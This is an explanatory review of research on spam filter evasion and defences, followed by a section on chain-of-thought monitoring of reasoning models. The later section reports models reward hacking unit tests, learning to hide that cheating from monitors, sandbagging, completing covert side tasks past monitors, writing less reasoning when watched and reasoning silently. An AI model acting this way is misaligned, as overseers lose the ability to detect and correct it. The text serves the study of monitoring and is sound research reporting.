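Spammers can change the words of a message far more easily than the servers, websites and bank accounts behind it. Developers have therefore tried to make word-based filters harder to fool and to rely less on words. They combine filters, retrain them on recent mail and try to keep spammers from learning how their messages were classified.

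### Choosing words that are hard to exploit

Developers often design a spam filter to check for only a few hundred words, because training on every word in the language is slow. They usually keep the words that give the best accuracy on past mail. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) warns that using a smaller set of words can make a filter easier to evade, because a spammer may not need to change as many.

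Suppose a spam message scores 3.5 points above the threshold on each of two filters. If one good word has a weight of −4 in the first filter, adding it gets the message through. If the strongest good words in the second filter have weights of −1, the spammer needs four of them. The two filters may still be equally accurate on ordinary mail.

Zhang and colleagues choose the set of features θ that maximises

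G(θ) + λS(θ)

where G is the filter's accuracy without an attack, S is the average number of words a spammer must change to get a message through, and λ sets how much S counts. One version of the method starts with no features. It tries adding each candidate word, trains a filter, simulates an attack on it and keeps the word that gives the highest total. It repeats this until the set is large enough.

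The researchers tested the method on TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They started from 500 candidate words and set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Under attack, the filters built this way always caught significantly more spam than filters with conventionally chosen words, and they did about as well without an attack. The method made evasion harder, but changing 20 words could still get almost any message through, even if the attacker knew only which words the filter used and practised on an imitation trained on 500 messages.

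It also takes a lot of computing, because every candidate word requires a new simulated attack. Earlier researchers had proposed a shortcut: checking how evenly a filter spreads its weights. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear filters and found almost no correlation between evenness and the number of changes an attacker needed. They suggest evenness is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect which words appear in the mail.

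### Filters that ignore good words

A more drastic defence is to stop good words from counting at all. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained filters that can't have negative weights. Such a filter flags a message x as spam if

w·x ≥ |b|, with every weight in w at least 0

Here w·x is the sum of the weights of the words in the message, and |b| is the threshold. Whenever training pushes a weight below zero, the program resets it to zero. Legitimate mail still affects the threshold, but no word can lower a message's score, so adding words never helps the spammer.

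The researchers compared these filters with ordinary ones on two TREC collections, assuming an attacker who knew every weight.

| Collection | Filter | Added words that got all spam through | Accuracy without attack | Spam caught without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ordinary | 7 | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| 2006 | No negative weights | No number works | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| 2007 | Ordinary | 4 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
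| 2007 | No negative weights | No number works | 93.6% | 94.0% |

Fleshman and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable, partly because makers of security products usually prefer misses to false alarms. That argument fits their malware tests, where the restricted models mainly produced more misses, but in the email tests false alarms rose too. If the test mail had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the published figures imply that the restricted filters blocked roughly 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007, which few email users would accept. For example, a real message from a mortgage lender contains some words typical of spam, and in these filters its other words can't offset them.

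The guarantee also covers only attacks that add words. Misspelling a telltale word or replacing it with a synonym removes it from the filter's input. Adding content can also remove something by accident. In one malware test, 0.6% of malicious files still got past the restricted model when the attacker added harmless content. The model had learned to count the blank padding after short files as weak evidence of malware, and the added content replaced some of that padding.

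Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the restricted one when there are signs of an attack. This would avoid most of the false alarms, but only if the operator can recognise an attack in time.

### Judging parts of a message separately

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found a less costly way to limit the effect of good words. Their best filter sorts the words of each message into three groups: typical of spam, typical of ham and neutral. It estimates separately how likely each group is to be spam, then combines the results:

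P(spam) = 1 − [1 − P(group 1)] × [1 − P(group 2)] × [1 − P(group 3)]

For example, if the groups have spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.01, the message's overall probability is 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.955. Good words go into the third group. Even if they lower its probability to zero, the total stays at about 0.955, because the suspicious words are in a different group.

The researchers sorted 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection by date and divided them into 11 batches. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam messages in the test mail. They set the thresholds so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

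| Filter | Spam caught, no words added | Spam caught, 500 words added to half |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message split in the middle | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words split into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Half of the spam was unaltered, so a result of 50% suggests that naive Bayes missed nearly every message with added words. The attack worked this well even though only about 10% of those words were among the 500 that the filters considered.

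A filter that splits the message in the middle works when the spammer puts all the good words at one end. It caught only 50.6% of spam when the researchers scattered those words through the message. Scattering made no difference to the filter that sorts by type of word, because that method doesn't depend on position.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested the filters against an attacker who knew the training mail and the filter's features and added every useful good word to every spam message. The three-group filter caught 74.3% of this spam, while the three ordinary filters caught less than 6%. But almost a quarter of the messages the three-group filter flagged were legitimate, and the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. They then trained a logistic regression filter only on words typical of spam. The attack had no effect on it, but it never caught more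 than 72.3% of spam. As in Fleshman and colleagues' tests, the filter lost useful evidence when the features that attackers can exploit were removed.

Some filters use data compression to deal with misspelled words. They build one statistical model of spam and another of legitimate mail, character by character, and check which one compresses a new message better. They cope well with disguised words because a misspelled word still shares most of its characters with the original, but they are still vulnerable to good words. With 500 good words added to half of the spam, the filter that Jorgensen and colleagues tested caught 62.7% of the spam when it read the first 10,000 bytes of each message. It did better when it read only 2,500 bytes, but mainly because the simulated spammer had put the good words at the end, which the filter often didn't reach.

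### Evidence from the network

All these filters judge text that the spammer writes. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) argued that filters should pay more attention to where messages come from. Spammers can reword a message much more easily than they can find a new internet provider, range of internet addresses or network of hijacked computers.

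Researchers collected more than 10 million messages at a domain with no real users between August 2004 and January 2006. As each message arrived, their server checked whether the address of the sending computer was on any of eight public blocklists. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one list, and more than half came from addresses on two or more. Because the domain received only spam, the test could not show how much legitimate mail the same lists would have blocked.

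This success surprised the researchers, because most of the sending computers appeared only briefly. About 85% of the addresses sent the domain fewer than 10 messages in the whole period. Some of the computers were known to have been infected with Bobax, a program that makes computers send spam, and more than 65% of these contacted the domain only once. Yet blocklists caught spam from the infected computers more often than spam in general. They had probably already sent spam to other domains, whose operators had reported them. A spammer can avoid notice at any one domain by sending it very little, but has to send a lot in total to make money, and shared lists combine reports from many domains.

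A few spammers got around blocklists by briefly claiming addresses that belonged to someone else. Networks on the internet tell each other which addresses they can deliver to, and a dishonest network can announce addresses that aren't its own. These spammers announced blocks of millions of addresses, sent spam from computers scattered across them, and then withdrew the announcement. About half of the addresses involved were on no blocklist. This method accounted for at most 10% of the spam and took far more skill than adding words to a message.

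Blocking whole networks instead of single addresses would be harder to evade, but it would stop legitimate mail. Twenty networks sent 36% of the spam, but some of the biggest sources were large American providers with many honest customers. Ramachandran and Feamster suggest treating mail from such sources with more suspicion, which a filter can do by adding points to the mail's spam score.

Blocklists are a simple form of sender reputation, which Gmail also used. A reputation is useful only if it belongs to an identity that spammers can't forge. The address of the computer that connects to the recipient's server is hard to forge, unlike most headers. Email authentication extends this protection to domain names by letting the recipient's server check whether a domain's owner authorised the message. But spammers can authenticate domains of their own, so a filter still has to place little trust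 in unfamiliar domains.

### What a spammer needs to make a sale

A link in a spam message leads to further evidence. In *Spamscatter*, Anderson, Fleizach and colleagues followed links from a feed of about 150,000 spam messages a day and grouped the linked websites by appearance. They found more than 2,000 separate sales operations and frauds on about 7,000 servers. More than half of the email campaigns lasted less than 12 hours, while half of the websites stayed active for at least a week. Only 6% of the operations used more than one physical server.

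One operation advertised software in more than 5,000 messages, which came from 85 computers in 30 countries. All of the messages led to three servers in China and Russia, so a filter that recognised those servers could have blocked the whole campaign, whatever the messages said. Spammers knew this, and more than two thirds of the operations used links that went through at least one intermediate page.

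Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, and bought medicines, imitation luxury goods and software from the advertised sites. They then compared the resources that each sale required:

- Domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk. A single registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily move to another.
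- Hijacked computers that could host or relay a website cost between $5 and $200 per thousand.
- A bank account for receiving card payments took days or weeks to set up. Just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods.

In the four months after the study, many sellers changed banks, but nearly all moved to banks already on the researchers' list. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) nevertheless warned against expecting spam to end if the three banks closed, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

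Card companies and the owners of counterfeited brands soon tried the idea. They made test purchases to identify sellers' payment accounts, then complained to the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the accounts of 40 sales programmes for two years. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account.

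| Next purchase | No complaint about the account (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, with no later success | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to move, which was expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who loses an account may also lose that money, which McCoy and colleagues estimate could exceed $1 million. Complaints worked best against counterfeit software, where brand owners pursued every new account sellers opened. In late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The campaign against medicine sellers was less thorough, and many of them survived.

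This defence works outside the filter, which has no access to a seller's bank account, by making spam less profitable. Profits may not have been large. A presentation by Savage (2013), one of the researchers in both payment studies, reports that one sales programme spent 70.8% of its revenue on direct costs and 12.8% on indirect costs, leaving a profit of 16.3%. A rise in costs equal to about a sixth of revenue would have eliminated that profit. Savage also notes that 10% of the spammers and other advertisers who work for such programmes bring in about 80% of the revenue, so defences that stop only the least capable spammers would have little effect on sales.

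### Combining filters

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several classifiers. Suppose an operator blocks a message if either of two filters flags it. Spam then gets through only if both filters miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two filters each miss 10% of spam and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But filters tend to miss the same messages. If the second filter misses 60% of the messages that the first one misses, together they miss 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. The second filter still misses only 10% of all spam, so testing each filter separately would not reveal this overlap.

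Blocking a message when either filter flags it also increases false alarms. If each filter flags 1% of legitimate mail, the pair may flag up to 2%. The operator could require both filters to agree, but then spam would get through if either filter missed it. The pair would miss 14% of spam in the example with overlapping errors and 19% in the example with independent errors.

Attacks make different classifiers' errors less independent. In Sultana and colleagues' experiments, a separate classifier missed about 10% of unaltered spam but 82% to 99% of the messages that had already fooled GPT-4o or Llama. If an attack gets half of the spam past one of those models, adding that classifier would reduce the share missed only from 50% to between 41% and just under 50%. If the classifier missed about 10% of those messages, as it did with unaltered spam, the share would fall to about 5%.

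Averaging the filters' scores can also help by forcing the spammer to add more good words. Suppose two filters consider different words and both score a spam message 3.5 points above the threshold. A good word with a weight of −4 in one filter and 0 in the other has an average weight of −2, so the spammer needs two such words instead of one to get below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) measured the security of spam filters by the average number of words a spammer must change, and showed that averaging linear filters can increase this number.

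The best protection comes from filters that use different kinds of evidence. Karlberger and colleagues' synonym substitutions, for example, worked much better against DSPAM than against the full SpamAssassin, which also checks links. To get past both checks, the spammer would have needed a new web address as well as new words. Two language models that read the same text give much less of this protection, even if different companies trained them.

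### Retraining

The simplest response to a new trick is to retrain the filter on messages that use it. In a second experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues added good words to half of the spam in the training mail as well as in the test mail. Adding just 10 words per training message raised the share of spam that logistic regression caught under the strongest attack from 56.7% to about 75%. With 30 words per training message, the good words began to make spam easier to catch. Adding more than 50 made little further difference.

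Retraining on attacks can slightly weaken a filter that already resists them. The three-group filter caught 5.5% less spam after this retraining, although it was still the best of the seven.

These gains depend on the spammer reusing the same words. In this experiment, the words in the training and test messages came from the same list of 1,000, and Jorgensen and colleagues point out that real spammers might not keep to the same list. Lowd and Meek's retraining test had the same limitation.

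A developer can try to prepare a filter for new attacks by simulating them. The developer trains the filter, works out how a spammer would evade it, adds the evasive messages to the training data and repeats. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* proves that if this process converges, the result minimises an upper bound on the filter's losses under attack. In experiments, the method did nearly as well as a more exact one and could handle larger problems. It also worked when the simulated attacker differed somewhat from the real one, but it can't prepare a filter for a trick nobody thought to simulate, such as moving the text into an image.

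How often a filter needs retraining depends on how quickly spam changes. Spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's techniques within a week, and more than half of the campaigns in Anderson and colleagues' data ended within 12 hours. An operator who retrains once a week would often learn from a campaign only after it was over. Operators can update a blocklist sooner, because adding one address takes much less time than collecting and labelling enough mail to retrain a filter.

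Labelling new examples by hand is often the main expense of retraining a filter. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues, 2009) describes an ensemble that detects when its performance may be getting worse and then retrains itself. On data from blogs, it needed far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule and stayed accurate without new manual labels. Spam blogs try to fool search engines rather than email filters, so the result may not apply to email.

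Attackers can also exploit automatic retraining. If a new trick fools most of the ensemble, its members may agree on the wrong answer, and retraining on that answer would make the error permanent. Graham-Cumming's attack with random eight-letter words worked on a filter that learned from its own verdicts. Human labels avoid this problem but bring others, as Gmail found when spammers voted for their own mail. An operator who wants to retrain quickly therefore needs protection against poisoned data, such as rejecting training messages that make the filter worse, but these checks take time.

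### Limits on feedback

Since many of the strongest attacks depend on feedback, operators can try to withhold it by blocking remote images or hiding the filter's verdicts. A server that accepts every message and silently moves some to the spam folder reveals less than one that rejects them. A quarantine like Kaspersky's also delays the feedback.

Lowd and Meek's results show roughly how much limiting feedback helps. An attacker without feedback needed about 4 times as many good words to get past naive Bayes, and about 17 times as many to get past the maximum entropy filter, as one who had used feedback to find the strongest words. The language models that Sultana and colleagues attacked also withstood unguided rewording far better than rewording guided by feedback.

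Feedback is hardest to limit at large free services such as Hotmail, where spammers sent test messages, because a spammer with an account can check both the inbox and the spam folder. A successful test is also most useful to spammers at these services, since the same filter protects millions of other accounts.

Hiding the verdicts doesn't help much if the attacker can build a good copy of the filter. Zhang and colleagues' attacker succeeded by using an imitation, without seeing the real filter's verdicts. A spammer can also test messages privately on SpamAssassin, or on a commercial language model if the target filter uses that model and the spammer can guess its instructions. The operator can keep some evidence private, such as users' reports and each sender's history, and a copy without it will be less accurate.

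The struggle over payment accounts shows that limits on feedback can hinder legitimate users. Here the investigators needed the feedback, because they had to complete a purchase to learn which bank a seller used. To stop them, 14 medicine programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and some demanded a copy of a driving licence or credit card, according to McCoy and colleagues. These checks made undercover purchases harder, but they also drove away real customers. An advertiser for one programme complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

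An email operator faces a milder form of the same problem. If a server silently hides a legitimate message, the sender doesn't know to try again or phone the recipient. The operator has to decide how much to inconvenience honest senders to slow dishonest ones.

### Why filters in use did better than filters in the laboratory

In laboratory tests, a few added words often defeated a filter completely. In practice, filters worked well enough that Jorgensen and colleagues wrote in 2008 that spam no longer seemed a serious threat to most users. Much of the difference comes from what the tests left out. Fleshman and colleagues' attacker, for example, knew every weight, and the filters had no evidence except the words. A working mail system also checks the sending computer, the links and the sender's history, and it may change before a spammer can use what they learned by testing it.

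Spammers also have to send so many messages that they become easier to block. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer selling a $50 product takes in $25,000 if 0.001% of recipients buy it, which means 500 sales from 50 million messages. If filters stop 99% of the messages, the spammer has to send 5 billion to make the same number of sales. Sending more messages hits more spam traps, draws more reports from users and puts more of the sending computers on blocklists. An attack that works on one message in a laboratory may therefore stop working long before the spammer has sent enough messages to profit from it.

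Real spam also has to lead to a purchase, which the laboratory tests did not require. The spammer must keep a working link and an offer that people can understand, and both give filters something to detect.

Nobody has measured how much each defence contributed. Operators changed many things at once, and the studies of blocklists, websites and payments each cover one part of the system at one time. The standard for success was also fairly low, because a missed spam message usually wastes only a few seconds of the recipient's time. Anderson and colleagues cite industry estimates of up to 85 billion spam messages a day in 2006. At that volume, defences that stopped 99% would still have let through 850 million a day.

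## Controlled tests of reasoning monitors

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early test of a reasoning monitor, which they used to catch a model cheating on programming tasks. The model earned a reward if its code passed automatic checks called unit tests, and it sometimes wrote code that bypassed the tests without solving the problem. The monitor was substantially better at catching this when it could read the model's chain of thought. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in the chain of thought, which researchers call obfuscation.

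### When training hides the reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, produced the same effect in a small model, Qwen 7B. They trained it on hard mathematics problems with a flawed grader that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. A monitor checked the chain of thought for signs of cheating, and the model earned more reward if the monitor found none. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

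A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how badly this can affect a monitor. The researchers trained a Qwen model on programming tasks with some visible tests and some hidden ones, and counted code as cheating if it passed only the visible tests. After training against a monitor, the model often cheated, and a monitor that read its chain of thought caught only 1.4% of the cheating. It also flagged 2.9% of the runs without cheating, about twice the rate for runs with cheating. This was a bad case because the researchers deliberately chose a version of the model that often cheated and concealed it.

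Baker and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by training only against monitors that see the model's outputs and not its chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still hide the reasoning, for two reasons. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, the reasoning influences the output that follows it, so a run with innocent-looking reasoning is more likely to earn a reward, and training then reinforces the reasoning along with the output. The paper offers a remedy for each problem, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

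Anwar and colleagues found that obfuscation can also arise when training puts no pressure on the chain of thought. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, but they still have to check whether it remains informative.

### Scoring monitorability

OpenAI built a large set of such checks for its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In its December 2025 summary, OpenAI describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, which fall into three types:

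| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Add something to the task, such as a hint, and see whether the model's answers change | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Set a task where they can reliably check the result for something like reward hacking | Whether the result has that property |

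The score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two success rates:

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 10% of cheating and flags 20% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

The score depends on whether the monitor reaches the right conclusion, even if the chain of thought is incomplete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the calculation if it can supply that fact itself.

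Intervention tests have to estimate how often the hint caused the hinted answer, because a model may give that answer without using the hint. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without. The hint's effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the hint accounts for about 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, of the hinted answers in runs that included it. A monitor that attributed all of those answers to the hint would overstate the hint's effect.

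Random variation can distort these tests. A hint with no real effect will still seem to have a positive effect almost half the time, and OpenAI at first scored all such cases. One of its tests involved sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The model's monitorability on this test appeared to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for hidden motives.

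They corrected this by using 60% of each problem's runs to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first group could not inflate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems showed a usable effect, they didn't report a score. With this method, the sandbagging test gave no reliable score after about step 600, and the apparent drop disappeared.

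### Reading reasoning compared with reading actions

In almost every setting that OpenAI tested, monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. The tests covered several of its own models as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but results varied by behaviour. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

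The benefit of seeing the reasoning also depends on the model being monitored. METR gave agents a side task to complete without the monitor noticing. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of these attempts they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be partly because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. Monitors also caught Claude very often from its actions alone, which left less room for improvement.

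Models that reason at greater length are generally easier to monitor. To study this, OpenAI trained a series of models using amounts of computing that differed by up to a factor of 100 in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could perform about as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

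Developers could therefore make a system easier to monitor by having a smaller model reason for longer. This would require more computation or slightly reduce performance, a tradeoff that OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them departed noticeably from the trend.

When OpenAI tested different models as monitors of GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they used more reasoning effort on each transcript. In a test on o4-mini, the extra effort helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

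More capable models are also better at avoiding detection. METR compared models by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Models with longer time horizons were better at monitoring and at hiding side tasks. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded. A developer that monitors its newest model with an older one may therefore detect fewer side tasks unless the older model can read the newer one's reasoning.

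Follow-up questions can also give a monitor more information. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with their earlier reasoning still in context, then had the monitor read the new chain of thought. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned only briefly, and asking repeatedly helped further. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, so the models were revealing more in their reasoning than in their answers. Because the questions come after the original response, a developer can reserve them for suspicious cases.

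All these results depend on how closely the tests resemble real misbehaviour. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor's miss rate in UK AISI's tests rose from under 1% to 23% when the sabotage attempts were better prepared.

### Can models control what they write?

To mislead a monitor through its chain of thought, a model would need some control over what it writes there. OpenAI tested for this control in early 2026 by giving models instructions about their reasoning. Each of more than 13,000 tasks paired a problem from an existing test with one instruction. For example, a model might have to solve a science problem while reasoning only in lowercase, avoiding certain relevant words or ending every sentence with a given word. The score was the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction.

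OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports results for 13 models, the leading ones of which followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They usually understood it, since they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the advantage levelled off as size increased. Control declined when models reasoned for longer. The researchers closely followed the training of only one model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, and its control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

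Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. An automatic search for prompts that would increase control found some that worked for the instructions used in the search, but they helped little with new instructions, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

These tests measure how well models follow odd instructions, which is only a proxy for how well they can hide a plan. Keeping thousands of words in lowercase may be harder than leaving out one incriminating remark. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests could overestimate or underestimate the risk, and that a better test would use models that already had bad aims and a reason to conceal them. It presents the scores as an early warning and began publishing them for each new leading model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

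By the end of the year, the warning signs were stronger. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones. The models still had trouble doing this when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The test didn't measure how often models leave things out without being asked.

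A model may not need much control over its written reasoning to become harder to monitor. The same news report mentions a test in which OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, and the agents wrote noticeably less reasoning. Writing less is easier than editing every sentence, and it leaves the monitor less to read.

OpenAI's view of reinforcement learning has also changed. The OLMo model lost control during training, but the November 2026 study from the first section linked both reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater control. The results may differ because the OLMo model practised mathematics, while commercial models train on many more kinds of tasks, some of which reward following detailed instructions.

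### Solving problems without writing

A model can also avoid a monitor by reasoning inside the network without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues argued that a model has to write out long chains of steps that depend on one another. How much protection this gives depends on how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write.

Researchers measure this by making a model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. UK AISI tested models this way on maths problems, rating each problem by how long a strong competition maths student would need to solve it. Earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released to its first customers in September 2026, could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and the models answer far faster.

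A separate group reached a similar result with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range of uncertainty is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, partly because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Astra is probably years ahead of the group's earlier forecast, which used data up to April 2026 and predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

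Unlike 40 minutes of competition mathematics, 40 minutes of planning sabotage requires an agent to find out about its surroundings, react to what happens and keep track of a plan over many actions. But the result weakens the argument that serious misbehaviour must leave written traces, because a model may now be able to work out internally some plans that would take a person half an hour.

To find the causes, OpenAI studied how different stages of a model's development affect its ability to reason without writing. One cause was better pretraining, which OpenAI measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model predicts text well. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Models that started with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought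 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence from several sources and also found a strong correlation between the two.

Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. A looped Transformer reuses the same layers several times for each token, so it can do more steps in sequence before it has to write anything. GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way.

Astra is the clearest sign that these abilities matter for monitoring. In December 2025, OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not seriously damage monitorability, which even rose during the early steps. Nine months later, according to The Stack, OpenAI's model card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitors did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when they could see everything the model wrote and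 did.

The cause of this drop is disputed. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model card, reports that OpenAI attributes the drop to Astra's greater capabilities, and that OpenAI rules out the new architecture and any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models' reasoning. The architecture is also hard to rule out entirely, because OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the outlook is worse, because developers could change an architecture or filter the data, but they are unlikely to give up capability.

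Reinforcement learning has had mixed effects on monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that rewarding models for computer-checkable answers can unintentionally make their reasoning easier to monitor. The improvement coincided with narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. It almost disappeared when the training tasks were very hard, and allowing longer reasoning during training could also reduce it.

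The paper also found that models were consistently less monitorable on harder test problems. This complicates the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. Hard problems may bring more of the reasoning into the text, but a monitor can still have trouble following it or telling which parts affected the result.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning. But its researchers see no sign that the trends will reverse on their own, and some properties that make models monitorable have weakened faster than they expected.

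### Training a model to be easier to monitor

The earlier experiments showed training making models harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues asked whether it could also do the opposite, and began by working out what a useful chain of thought must contain. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y the fact that the monitor wants to know, such as whether the output cheats. The quantity I(Y; Z | X), called conditional mutual information, measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. They proved that it limits how much the chain of thought can improve a monitor's accuracy:

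0 ≤ accuracy gain ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

For example, if the chain of thought provides 0.005 units of information about cheating (measured with natural logarithms), even a perfect monitor can gain at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points, from reading it.

Developers rarely know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour they will need to detect, so they cannot directly train for every Y. Anwar and colleagues proposed making the chain of thought more informative about the output as a whole. The two quantities are related by

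I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers information about the output that is irrelevant to Y. For example, a chain of thought may describe in detail which algorithm a program will use without revealing that the program detects the test cases and returns stored answers. Making the reasoning more informative can therefore improve monitoring but is not guaranteed to.

A real monitor may misread the reasoning or fail to recognise misbehaviour even when the chain of thought is informative. Anwar and colleagues believe failure to recognise misbehaviour is more common today, because current models have little ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If models developed private codes, a copy of the same model would be best at reading them, but developers would then be relying on the model they were trying to check.

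To turn this into a training method, the researchers have a model attempt each prompt several times. They then check how much more likely each output is after its own chain of thought than after the chains of thought from the other attempts. In the October paper, the reward for attempt i is

r(i) = (1 / length of o(i)) × [ln P(o(i) | x, z(i)) − ln((1/n) Σ P(o(i) | x, z(k)))]

where the sum covers all n attempts at the prompt. Suppose there are four attempts, and the output is a single token with a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the chain of thought would reveal nothing specific about it, and the reward would be 0.

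This reward involves no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It also needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues found that this reward could preserve monitorability about as well as a method that used correct labels to reward the model whenever a monitor reached the right conclusion.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* added two safeguards. One caps the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so training focuses on the chains of thought that reveal least. The other limits how much training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. Without this limit, a model could earn the reward with a private code, such as beginning its reasoning with a certain word whenever it was about to cheat.

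The researchers tried the method on the Qwen model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| Training | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward, without the limit on outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward, with both safeguards | 37.4% | 3.9% |

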